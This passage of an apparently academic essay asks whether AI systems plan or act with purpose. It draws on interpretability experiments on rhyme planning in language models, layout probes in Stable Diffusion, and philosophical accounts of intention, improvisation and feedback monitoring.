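The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to break the model's activity down into about 30 million "features", most of which are supposed to respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the ending changed too, so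 the model seems to have planned backward from the ending as well as forward to it.

The researchers also injected features for words that the model had no reason to choose. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line ended in "night". When they injected "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, they intervened at each position in turn, and only the intervention at the line break had any effect.

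The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because both the model and the tool belong to Anthropic, so they have had to look for similar planning in models that anyone can download.

### Looking for the same plan in other models

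The results have been mixed. Maar and colleagues replaced Anthropic's tool with a much simpler one and tried it on 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over first lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to push the model from the first rhyme to the second, applying the push to a single token. One of Google's Gemma models followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

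Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line prepared for the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to complete what was left. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. If a model chose its rhyme only on reaching the last word, we wouldn't expect the earlier words to help predict it. Maar and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested plan in this way.

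Changing the model's representation of the last word of the first line worked in every model, but changing its representation at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The last word of the first line determines which rhyme the model needs, so changing its representation may be closer to changing the request than to changing the model's plan for meeting it.

Hanna and Ameisen are more sceptical. In the larger Qwen models they tested, rhyming seemed to rely mostly on a late lookup. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line ending became active, and the model then drew on the sound at the end of the first line. Changing that sound made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach than the words they would have written without the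 change. Hanna and Ameisen therefore found forward planning in couplets but little backward planning.

The two groups may disagree partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so that only the wording of the second could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to push the model towards the new rhyme, which might hide a small contribution from the wording. If so, the models do prepare for their rhymes, but only slightly.

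In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show most clearly why a probe's result needs to be checked with an intervention. They tested Qwen, Gemma and Meta's Llama models at more than ten sizes. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word after it. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In those two models, the line break contained information about the rhyme, but the models were using the last word of the first line instead.

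The 63% figure is rough because it rests on five pairs of poems with twenty samples each, and the estimated range is 48% to 78%. Five of Gemma's attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another, accounted for about 90% of the effect.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four small models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. His experiments also show that an intervention can work without revealing a plan. When he pushed the model towards a new word just before the rhyme, the probability of that word rose to 0.48 in one model and 0.85 in another. By then there was nothing left to plan, so the push acted directly on the next word. When he pushed at the line break instead and let the model write the whole line, the injected word was the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme stayed the same.

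In his most direct test, Jacopin replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He describes this as a limit on how far Anthropic's finding extends, not a refutation of it, since his models were far smaller. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the rhyming task, and that it switches between planning and improvising when it writes code.

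Not all language models hold a rhyme at the line break. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters does this and a Llama model with 70 billion doesn't. None of the models tested is among the strongest of 2026, so we can't infer from their failures what current systems can't do.

### A layout inside the noise

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment for pictures, an early one. The researchers looked for signs of an overall layout in the attention layers of the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open-source diffusion model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The purely local networks that Kamb and Ganguli explained have no such layers.

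They generated 1,000 pictures, removing the noise in fifteen steps each time, and kept 617 that were suitable. Other programs then marked the main object in each finished picture and estimated how far away everything in it was. Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict these results from Stable Diffusion's activity at each step. They scored the outline of the main object with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 if the predicted area $A$ and the actual area $B$ match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap:

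$$D=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The average score was already 0.84 at step 5 and rose only to 0.85 at step 15. Probes on a network with random weights never scored above 0.30. At step 5, the picture still looked like noise to a person. In one example, the probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at that step, while a program designed to estimate depth could not get a usable estimate from the picture until step 11.

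The researchers then kept the description and starting noise the same but altered the network's activity during the first five steps, so that the probe would place the main object around 100 pixels away in each direction. In the finished pictures, the object tended to move to match. The median Dice score between the new position and the object that appeared was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. Changing the represented depth also worked, with a median error of 0.63 compared with 1.02. Late interventions didn't move the object effectively, so the layout seems to be settled early.

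This is a representation of the result that exists before the result is visible and helps to bring it about. But it may be less like Marx's architect than it first appears, because the network begins changing the picture at the first step rather than finishing a layout first. It passes only the partly cleaned picture to the next step, not its internal activity, so it has to work out the layout again each time. A sketch that an artist gradually paints over might be a better comparison than a blueprint. The layout also covers only where things are and how far away they are, and the experiment concerns a single model that is now old.

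### When the plan is written in words

Pearson and colleagues mention that many image generators, such as Leonardo, have a built-in language model that rewrites the user's request. The rewritten request looks like a plan that anyone could read, because it exists before the picture and the image model receives it as input.

A program may receive a text without following it. Chen and colleagues moved objects without changing the description, so the description had not fixed where they went. Even a text that specifies positions might not affect them. Suppose a user asks for a jug and a bowl, and the rewritten request puts the jug on the left. To find out whether those words control where the jug appears, someone would have to change "left" to "right", keep the user's request and the starting noise the same, and see whether the jug moves. They would need to repeat this with many requests and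 compare the results with those from changing words that shouldn't matter.

How often the picture departs from the text doesn't show whether the text guides it. A generator that nearly always puts jugs on the left would seem to follow the original instruction to put one there, even if it ignored the text. The text might also guide a generator that often fails to match it, much as a sketch can guide a clumsy painter who departs from it. The same applies to a generator that makes a rough draft before its final picture. Someone would have to move the jug in the draft and see whether it moves in the final picture. If it doesn't, the draft is not a plan.

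### Representing an outcome and wanting it

These experiments bear directly on a claim by Pearson and colleagues that AI systems appear to be "unable to mentally represent (even approximately) or desire their target outputs" before producing them. In support, they quote a 2020 paper, written before any of these experiments, which says that beliefs and desires can't plausibly be attributed to current AI.

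Pearson and colleagues make two claims, and the evidence affects them differently. The claim about representation is easy to refute because it includes the words "even approximately". Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the last word of a line it hadn't begun, Stable Diffusion represented a layout that nobody could yet see, and the Sokoban network represented routes it hadn't taken. In each case, changing the representation changed the outcome to match. So some present systems can represent their outputs in advance, in the weak sense of "represent" used in this report.

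Pearson and colleagues could reply that they wrote "mentally", and that a mental representation must be conscious. No probe or intervention described here could settle whether a system's representations are conscious. But then their claim would no longer bear on whether these systems plan in the sense that matters to the argument about structure. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that goals, understood as "program end points", are present in a system before it starts generating, because they need this to explain why its outputs aren't accidents.

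The evidence also doesn't show that AI systems in general foresee what they make. Where the researchers found a plan in Haiku, it concerned the end of a line rather than the whole poem. Several other models showed no sign of a plan at the line break. Two of them contained the relevant information, but it had almost no influence.

The claim about desire is unaffected, because a system can represent an outcome without using it as a goal. For a representation to be a goal even in a weak sense, the system has to produce the outcome it represents, and should also keep pursuing that outcome when something interferes with its method.

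The Sokoban network did better than Haiku at reaching the same end when the means changed. When researchers forced it off the short route, it usually still got the boxes onto their targets by the long one. When researchers injected "rabbit" after a line ending in "light", Haiku wrote smoothly towards the new word and gave up the rhyme that the couplet called for. The planned word controlled the line, but nothing in the model brought the line back to what the user had asked for. The two systems therefore differ in how they use what they represent, although someone who thinks that desire has to be conscious won't accept the Sokoban network's persistence as desire either.

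## Making something on purpose without a plan

Several of the language models in those experiments seem to write a couplet without choosing its rhyme in advance. This would show that they have no purpose in writing it only if purpose required a plan. The argument from planning was only that a plan of the right kind is enough for purpose. Someone who says the local-rule program has no purpose because it has no plan is assuming that purpose requires one, and people who improvise seem to be counterexamples.

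### Swallows, scribes and a falling tripod

Aristotle argued in the *Physics*, in the fourth century BCE, that natural things happen for the sake of ends. He imagines an opponent who says that rain falls because vapour cools, not to make the corn grow, and that front teeth may likewise just happen to come up sharp. Aristotle replies that teeth nearly always come up this way, whereas the results of chance are rare. He adds that swallows build nests and spiders spin webs for an end, although they neither deliberate nor have a craft.

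A maker can have a purpose without deliberating, which answers the objection that a craftsman deliberates and a swallow doesn't. Aristotle's own answer is that "Art does not deliberate", where "art" means skilled making in general, as it did for Kant. Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness*, calls this claim puzzling, because some craftsmen obviously need to deliberate. Aristotle himself says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about medicine and navigation, though not about how to write the letters of the alphabet. The alphabet example is enough here, because a practised scribe makes each stroke for the sake of the letter without considering how to make it.

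The scribe may still have the letter in mind. In the *Metaphysics*, the form of what a craftsman makes is in his soul before it is in the material. So the scribe acts with purpose and without deliberation, but not clearly without foresight.

In one of Aristotle's examples of chance, a tripod falls over and lands on its feet, so that someone could sit on it, but it didn't fall in order to be a seat. In another, a horse wanders off and so escapes some danger, though it didn't go there for safety. Both results would have been worth aiming at, but nothing happened for the sake of them. The local-rule chequerboard differs because it comes out every time, and Aristotle takes regularity as a sign that something isn't due to chance. He then infers that it must be for an end, but that doesn't follow. Eclipses are regular too, and he suggests in the *Metaphysics* that an eclipse may not be for the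 sake of anything.

### Planning to plan

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that people act intelligently only if they first consider what to do and then do it. Suppose a chess player's move is intelligent only because she planned it intelligently. Planning can also be done well or badly, so her planning would be intelligent only if she had intelligently planned how to plan, and so on without end, which means she could never make a move.

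The regress can start when someone chooses a rule or when he applies it. Someone who sees a man drowning might remind himself of a moral rule before he swims out. It already takes good sense to think of that rule rather than, say, a recipe, and he also has to apply it to the situation. A soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy isn't yet a shrewd general, because general principles can't cover every detail of a particular battle. Ryle accepts that people often plan and that planning often helps. He concludes that sensible acts differ from silly ones in "not their parentage but their procedure", meaning in how they are done rather than in what came before them.

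This regress argument is about intelligence, and it carries over to purpose only if planning is itself done on purpose. A painter works out a composition on purpose, but the planning chequerboard program can fill its table by ordinary rules without an earlier table. A defender of planning can therefore stop the regress by saying that plans ultimately come from processes that have no purpose. The regress refutes the view that every purposeful step, including each step of planning, needs a plan, but not the view that purpose requires just one plan, wherever it came from.

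Ryle thinks that acting intelligently requires applying a standard as well as satisfying it. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but neither applies a standard, and we credit the intelligence to the people responsible for them. Someone who applies a standard is ready to notice and correct her lapses, to repeat and improve on what went well, and to learn from other people's examples. She may be unable to state the standard, just as a witty person can tell good jokes from bad ones without having a recipe for either.

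One of Ryle's examples is a clown who trips and tumbles on purpose, just as a clumsy man does by accident. Ryle argues that tripping on purpose is one process, not an inner act of forming a purpose followed by a trip. But the clown has rehearsed, so he probably has a plan in the sense used here. A better example of acting on purpose without a plan is a clown who stumbles unexpectedly, gets a laugh, and stumbles again.

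### An improvised line

In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle distinguishes a *prior intention*, which someone forms before acting and might express as "I'm going to do this", from an *intention in action*, which they have while acting and might express as "I'm doing this". Every intentional action involves an intention in action, but many lack a prior intention.

Suppose a woman on the telephone picks up a pen and starts a line on the back of an envelope. She hasn't decided to draw. She takes the line round a coffee stain, loops it back and runs it along the edge. She draws it intentionally, because her sense of what she is doing guides her hand as it moves. According to Searle, an intention in action is satisfied only if the intention itself causes the movement. If someone jogs her elbow and the pen happens to go where she was about to take it, the line looks as she wanted, but she didn't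 draw that part.

Even a planned action has many unplanned parts. A man who plans to drive to his office doesn't form a prior intention for every change of gear, yet he changes gear intentionally. Proust (2012), in *Action*, describes Searle's account of such unplanned actions as one of the two main parts of his theory of action, and says that unplanned actions share part of the structure of planned ones. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, agrees that people can act intentionally on the spur of the moment. A prior intention may also never lead to action, because the person may forget it, change her mind, or be prevented from acting.

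So purpose doesn't require a prior intention, but an intention in action still represents what the person is doing now. The nearest thing in AARON is the signpost that steered the pen along each section of a line, although a signpost is also a very small plan. The neighbour rule has only an instruction to fill the present square. That instruction might count as an intention in action to fill the square, if the term is used loosely. It wouldn't count as an intention to draw a chequerboard, because no state of the program represents one, even while it is drawing.

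### The unfinished picture

R. G. Collingwood thought that even serious art doesn't need a plan. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), he says that a craftsman knows what he wants to make before he makes it, so someone who sets out to make a table with only a vague idea of its size is no craftsman. An artist, in Collingwood's sense, is expressing an emotion, and doesn't know what emotion it is until he has expressed it. A sculptor playing with clay, for example, may find it turning into a little dancing man under his fingers. Collingwood doesn't claim that art has to be unplanned, and many works are products of both art and craft. He also insists that an artist who works without a plan still acts consciously and voluntarily.

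Vincent Tomas raised a problem for views of this kind in "Creativity in Art" (1958). A rifleman can see the target before he fires, so it's easy to say what he is trying to do and whether he has done it. A creative artist has no such target, since if he could foresee the finished picture exactly, he would already have created it. Yet he crosses out a line or scrapes off some paint because it is wrong. Tomas concluded that the artist has critical control over the work without foreseeing the result. It isn't clear how the artist can tell that something is wrong if he doesn't know what the finished picture will be.

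In "On the Creation of Art" (1965), Monroe Beardsley argued that the unfinished work guides each step of its making. He rejected the idea that something already complete, such as an emotion waiting for expression, pushes the work along, and also the idea that a goal pulls it. Suppose a painter puts a heavy patch of red low on the left, and the canvas now looks lopsided. She could balance the red with something on the right or make the picture more lopsided still, but she had neither possibility in mind before the red was there. Beardsley says that a poet at work is finding out whether he wants to mean what he has said, rather than checking it against something he already meant.

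On its own, this answer doesn't distinguish the painter from Moura's robots. RAP also bases its next step on what is already on the canvas, adding more red paint when its sensors detect red. But the painter finds the canvas lopsided and cares whether it is. She can work out what to do next from a half-finished picture only because she judges it, so Beardsley's account has to include her standards as well as the marks on the canvas.

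### How vague an aim can be

Painters often say they don't know what they are going to paint. Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, quotes Picasso saying that he doesn't know in advance what he will put on the canvas or which colours he will use. Francis Bacon said that he began with an intention, but that what really happened came about as he worked. Such remarks are weak evidence of how a picture was made, and Picasso seems to have said different things at different times. Allen (2025), in *The Programming Theory of Creativity*, mentions him saying that a painting never really changes from start to finish.

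In 2019 Hertzmann, a computer scientist who had written painting algorithms, set out to make a realistic digital watercolour of the Radcliffe Camera, a domed library in Oxford. Halfway through, he became frustrated and drew ink outlines over the paint. The result was neither accurate nor in the style he had intended, but he was happy with it. He concludes that his goal all along had been to make a good picture, and that realism was only his first idea of how to do it.

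The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman go further and argue that great discoveries can come from having no objective. One of their examples is Elvis Presley, whose sound emerged while he was playing around in the studio. Hertzmann replies that Presley and his band did have an objective, which was to record a good song. This seems right, because even an aim that vague can rule things out. The aim of making a good picture, for example, made the first watercolour unsatisfactory and the ink worth trying.

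The improviser's aim of making "a good picture" represents an outcome, however sketchily, but it would be misleading to call it a plan. A plan in Bratman's sense is useful because it settles questions in advance, and this aim doesn't settle what to paint, in what style, or where to begin. The painter can recognise when she has met her aim, but nothing tells her beforehand what a picture that meets it will look like.

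The vagueness also makes it risky to infer a maker's purpose from the finished work. The Beatles' song "Get Back" began with Paul McCartney improvising on a guitar. The band later considered turning it into a protest against anti-immigration policies, using a chorus they already had. Hertzmann points out that if they had released that version, listeners would surely have assumed that the song came from the message.

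### From a broad aim to a brushstroke

Antonia Peacocke's "refinement model", which Allen describes and criticises, is one of two recent theories that try to explain how someone can intend a work without having foreseen it. Early on, the artist encounters a "proto-work", which she can't yet describe but can refer to as "this" or "that". The proto-work sets a standard for the actual work, which she refines until the two match. She intends the result under the description "whatever does justice to that", so it can still surprise her.

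Allen objects that plenty of creative work involves no proto-work. His main example is a naturalist who decides to investigate the beetles in her garden and comes across one with markings she has never seen. She was looking for beetles, but nothing required her to find this one. Peacocke could perhaps reply that in painting, a proto-work may appear only once there is some paint on the canvas. But then the proto-work would be hard to distinguish from Beardsley's unfinished picture.

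In Allen's own theory, a broad "planning intention" constrains narrower "implementation intentions" by making some of them more probable without determining them. Allen calls this relation "programming for", a phrase he adapts from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. For example, a novelist intends to write science fiction about society and climate change. This makes him more likely to intend to look up climate models or sketch a plot about settling in space, and less likely to intend to bend some metal. While working on the plot, he reads some articles about reducing the population, and suddenly thinks of a twist in which the spaceship has no destination. He never planned the twist, but it came out of things he was doing to write the novel.

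Greater probability can't be enough, though. Deciding to write a novel can also make someone much more likely to form the narrower intention of cleaning the kitchen, which isn't part of writing the novel. As with the climber whose grip loosened, the content of the aim has to guide what results from it, so the narrower intentions have to serve the broad one. Very simple machines can also raise a probability. When RAP changes from its random mode to its colour mode, some strokes become much more likely than others, but the mode doesn't represent anything for those strokes to serve.

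The theory does better with surrealist automatism, in which an artist lets the pencil wander without aiming for any image. Allen suggests that the planning intention is just to produce a drawing by this technique, and that each movement of the pencil has its own small intention. The artist is still drawing on purpose, even though he has hardly any control over how the drawing will look.

### Between accident and intention

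Gaut's example of spilled paint shows that an accident isn't enough for creativity. It isn't enough for purpose either, since whoever knocked over the paints wasn't trying to make anything. Pearson and colleagues report that Gaut thinks intention is missing. He says the same of a tree with an elegant canopy, which can't be creative because it has no beliefs or desires. But an example of an accident can show only that something is missing, and something other than an intention might supply it.

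Peter Langland-Hassan (2026), in a passage that Pearson and colleagues quote at length, suggests that "tuning" is one way to produce something that is neither intended nor accidental. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise because of the tuning, not because the guitar intended it. He says that training tunes a neural network in a similar way, through millions of parameters, and that genes and experience have tuned the songwriter Neil Young. Young's subconscious may produce songs that he never intended to write, but they aren't flukes either.

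Some results are neither accidental nor intended, including many of the pictures made by local rules. For the regrowing lizard, for example, training adjusted the rule until the picture reliably grew back. But tuning a system doesn't show that it has a purpose, just as tuning a guitar doesn't show that the guitar is trying to harmonise.

Pearson and colleagues argue that tuning is not enough even for creativity, because a tuned system might produce one good picture by luck, or the same picture every time. They propose that being creative means having an *ability*, in the sense that the system's internal organisation enables it to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. An intention is one sign of this ability. Others are repeated success, some controlled unpredictability, being able to explain the work afterwards, having been designed to create, and adapting to obstacles.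 No single sign is necessary. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but *Wuthering Heights* was not a fluke, because she planned it, overcame difficulties in writing it, and had many smaller ideas along the way.

This may be a good account of creativity, but it is less helpful about purpose. Pearson and colleagues say that the system must be able to repeat its success in a "goal-directed (i.e., non-random)" way, but a process can be non-random without having a goal. Each turn of a kaleidoscope gives a new and attractive pattern, and the mirrors guarantee its symmetry, yet the kaleidoscope has no goal. Pearson and colleagues could exclude it, since they use the word "agent" only for goal-directed systems. But then they assume a system's goals before they judge its creativity, so its creativity can't be evidence that it has them.

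Many of the other arguments in this literature concern creativity alone. Some philosophers say that calling someone creative is a form of praise, and that only those who are responsible for what they do deserve praise. Whether or not they are right, people do many things on purpose that deserve no praise. Fernandez (2025), in *Emerging Ideas*, argues that creativity requires some independence from rules, which makes it puzzling how a program could be creative when an algorithm consists entirely of rules. Purpose raises no such puzzle, since a cook who follows a recipe exactly is still making dinner on purpose. Purpose doesn't require novelty either. Allen describes someone who completes a paint-by-numbers sunset without departing from the design. The painting isn't creative, but its maker clearly had a purpose.

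Two of the signs of creative ability are relevant to purpose. An intention formed before the work is evidence of an aim, though the improvisers show that it isn't the only kind of evidence. Adapting to obstacles is evidence that something is guiding the work while it is under way.

### What a local-rule system would need

The improvisers show that the lack of a plan doesn't rule out a purpose. This removes one objection to the local-rule program but gives no reason to think it has a purpose. The woman with the envelope and the painter with the lopsided canvas have no plan, but they have aims, and standards by which a mark can seem right or wrong to them. To argue that the program is like them, someone would have to find something in it that functions as those aims and standards do.

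The neighbour rule does not set a standard of keeping filled squares apart, as the program's response to the stray mark shows. The mark was in the second square of the top row. Because the rule looks only left and up, the program's first move was to fill the corner beside the mark, and nothing in the program registered the two touching squares as a fault. A person improvising under the same constraint might also have missed the mark, but she would see the problem once someone pointed it out.

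The 2009 version of AARON worked without an overall plan, as improvisers do, but only Cohen could judge the results.

Hertzmann outlines what a program would need to work more like a painter. Someone might give it a goal, such as a nice painting of a tree in any style. It would choose a strategy, work on one part of the picture for a while, look at the result, and choose again, with more randomness early on than near the end. To do this, it would need a model of how an artist judges a picture in progress, including how it looks and whether it is new. In 2022 he called building such a model a "grand challenge", though he thought even a rough one might be useful.

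If a program had such a standard, the intervention test could detect it. Researchers could give the program the same half-finished picture twice, changing only the suspected standard, for example from a preference for balance to a preference for crowding. If the standard guides the work, the program should finish the picture differently each time, in ways that fit the change. This would be evidence of an aim even if the program never represented either finished picture beforehand. The neighbour rule contains no standard to change apart from the rule itself.

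## Monitoring: correcting the work against an aim

A painter without a plan can still see that something is wrong with her canvas and change it. Some writers have thought that this sort of correction is what makes behaviour purposeful, with or without a plan. If they are right, whether a drawing program has a purpose depends less on its planning than on whether it checks its drawing and corrects mistakes.

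### The torpedo and the clock

The best-known version of this view appears in Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The essay ignores how a thing works inside and considers only its inputs and outputs. It calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a goal, which is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.

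Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this is vague, but deny that it makes every machine purposeful. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is different, because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

It does this by negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls what the torpedo does next. Suppose a pen should be on a line but is 10 mm to one side of it. After each reading, a controller moves the pen back by $k$ times the error $e$, so that

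$$e_{n+1}=(1-k)\,e_n$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the error shrinks to 5 mm, then 2.5 mm, and keeps halving. If $k$ is 2.5, the pen overshoots to 15 mm on the other side, then swings back to 22.5 mm on the first side, and the error keeps growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light and misses it in this way. They compare it to patients with a diseased cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths, until the water spills.

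A purposeful act doesn't need feedback throughout. A snake strikes too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, and someone can set a machine to hit a light it can't detect. The stored-list chequerboard program is like that machine because it puts its marks in the right places without reading the sheet. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also say that a purposeful thing needs signals from its goal at some time, so it is hard to tell how they would have classified the program.

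"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not require foresight for purpose. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, and both are purposeful. Marx distinguished the architect from the bee by foresight, but in this paper foresight only makes the pursuit more effective.

### Looking for something that is not there

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the essay from its first definition onwards. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then a still object is behaving whenever something moves near it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with some exasperation that he seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their paper.

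He also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall ends up in a definite relation to the wall, so why is the wall not its goal? Feedback answers this fairly well, because a torpedo turns when its target ship moves, whereas the stone would roll on as before if someone moved the wall. A similar test can show what the torpedo is following. If it homes in on sound and someone tows a noisy decoy behind the ship, it will probably go for the decoy. In that case its goal, if it has one, is the noise, and only the navy has the goal of sinking ships.

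Another of his objections is harder to answer. People often pursue things that don't exist. A woman may search a drawer for a key she threw away last year. She is certainly searching on purpose, but no signals can reach her from a key that isn't there. He preferred to explain purpose by the agent's desires and beliefs, including tacit ones.

Rosenblueth and Wiener held that purpose is useful to science only if we can recognise it from the act, without speculating about the inner nature of whatever acts. Machines and animals that behave alike should therefore get the same description. This is a reason not to exclude machines in advance, but it doesn't explain the woman's search for the key, in which she picks up one key after another and puts each one back. Something in her must specify which key would do, and a method that ignores what is inside her can't account for it.

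A torpedo gets both its goal and its signals from its target. A painter has no such target, because the finished picture doesn't exist yet. The canvas shows her only its present state, and she can find an error only by comparing that state with a standard that she brings to it. The standard can be as loose as the preference for balance that Beardsley's account of painting needed.

### Loops within loops

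The psychologists George Miller and Eugene Galanter and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram built a standard of this kind into their basic unit of behaviour. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), they called the unit TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". Someone hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood. If the head sticks up, she hits it and tests again. Once it is flush, she goes on to the next job. Hitting the nail contains smaller loops, such as lifting the hammer until it is high enough. On their account, a plan is a hierarchy that controls the order of such operations.

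This joins planning to monitoring, because every step includes a test for whether it is finished. But each test can be very narrow. The woman could drive in every nail perfectly and still put the shelf on the wrong wall. AARON's line-drawing had the same limitation, since it checked the pen frequently but not whether the drawing was turning out as intended.

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie sorts intentions into three levels, which people use to check different things. *Sculpting the space of actions* (Keestra, 2014) explains them using an opera singer who flies in for a single performance of *Don Giovanni*. He forms *distal* intentions beforehand, when he reads the stage directions and decides how to play the part. His *proximal* intentions fit these decisions to the present situation, using what he sees on stage and remembers about his own abilities. His *motor* intentions turn these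 into particular movements, too quickly for conscious choice. In Pacherie's account, he uses proximal intentions to track how the action is going and watch for side effects, which he can't do with motor intentions.

A sign painter's hand may wobble on a curve and correct itself before she notices, which takes only motor control. To notice that wet paint is about to run into the next letter, she needs a wider view of what she is doing now. To notice that she is painting the wrong shop's name, even if she is painting it well, she has to refer back to what she set out to do. When someone says that a program monitors its work, we need to know which of these its monitoring resembles.

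In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used monitoring to explain what makes a movement an action. He argued that the agent must guide the movement while it is happening, and he rejected the idea that the difference lies in what caused it. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in. As Keestra puts it, the mechanisms that monitor and intervene stay passive until they are needed. So a program that makes no corrections on a clean sheet may still be monitoring its work, and we would have to disturb the sheet to find out.

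Guidance, in Frankfurt's sense, requires neither a plan nor deliberation. He says a spider walking along the ground is acting, but a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them is not. The creature itself must guide the movement, however. When a person's pupils widen in dim light, the movement is purposive, but a mechanism in the person guides it, not the person. Frankfurt has no exact test for when a mechanism's guidance counts as the whole creature's. Such a test would be hard to apply to a program, because we can't simply point to an animal and ask what it is doing.

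### The thermostat

An old-fashioned thermostat regulates the temperature of a room roughly as the pupil regulates the light entering the eye. It contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch and the heating comes on. As the room warms, the strip bends back and opens the switch. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes the temperature at which the switch closes and opens.

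By the 1943 definition, the thermostat has a goal and corrects its errors. Its dial setting works somewhat like a represented aim, because when we change the setting, the thermostat's behavior changes to match. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that we can ascribe beliefs to machines this simple, such as the belief that the room is too cold. John Searle replied that a theory of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies thermostats have beliefs is wrong.

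Calling this absurd isn't an argument. A better objection is that the thermostat can't adapt its means to its end, which was one of the conditions on a plan. It responds to one quantity in one way, and its setting only fixes where the contact sits. If someone holds a candle under it in a freezing room, it turns the heating off. People also act on misleading evidence, but a person who was still cold could find the candle and move it, or light a fire if the heating was broken.

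If correcting an error is enough to have a purpose, then thermostats have purposes. Someone can accept this, but then showing that a program has a purpose in this sense shows very little. Anyone who wants purpose to mean more has to ask what the system compares and what it can do when it finds a difference.

### Four grades, and a chequerboard with an eraser

The table separates four grades of monitoring, with examples from the five-by-five sheet.

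| Grade | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a variable | Moves some quantity back towards a setting | Steers the pen back when it drifts from the middle of a row |
| Comparing the work with a represented aim | Checks what is there against a representation of what should be there, and corrects the difference | Erases a mark on a square that should be white |
| Finding the cause of a mismatch | Works out why the error happened and deals with that | Discovers that marks appear wherever the pen lifts, and changes the leaking pen |
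| Revising the aim | Changes what would count as success because of how the work is going | Keeps the stray mark and builds a different picture around it |

A system can have one of these abilities without having the ones above it in the table. For example, someone might give up an aim without knowing why the work kept going wrong.

Neither the stored-list program nor the local-rule program could correct the stray mark in row 1, column 2. Now suppose the planning program can read the sheet and erase. It compares each square with its stored board, finds a black square where the board has white, and erases it. The finished picture has no wrong squares, and the program has checked its work against a represented aim. But its monitoring consists only of comparing and erasing, so if someone keeps putting the mark back, the program will keep erasing it.

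The perfect board doesn't show this by itself, because a local rule with an eraser can also produce one. Suppose we add an instruction to the neighbour rule: if this square and the one to its left are both filled, erase the one to the left. The program fills the corner, reaches the stray mark, and erases the corner. It then draws the opposite chequerboard, with twelve filled squares and no faults. This was luck, because if the stray mark had been in column 4, the program would have erased column 3 and left two empty squares side by side. The lizard that grew back followed a much better rule, but it also regained its shape without comparing anything with a picture of a lizard.

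So a single recovery is weak evidence of an aim. We can get stronger evidence by trying other disturbances and by changing the suspected aim. For example, if we switch one entry in the planning program's stored board from black to white, the program will erase a mark that it would otherwise have left alone.

### FRIDA photographs the canvas

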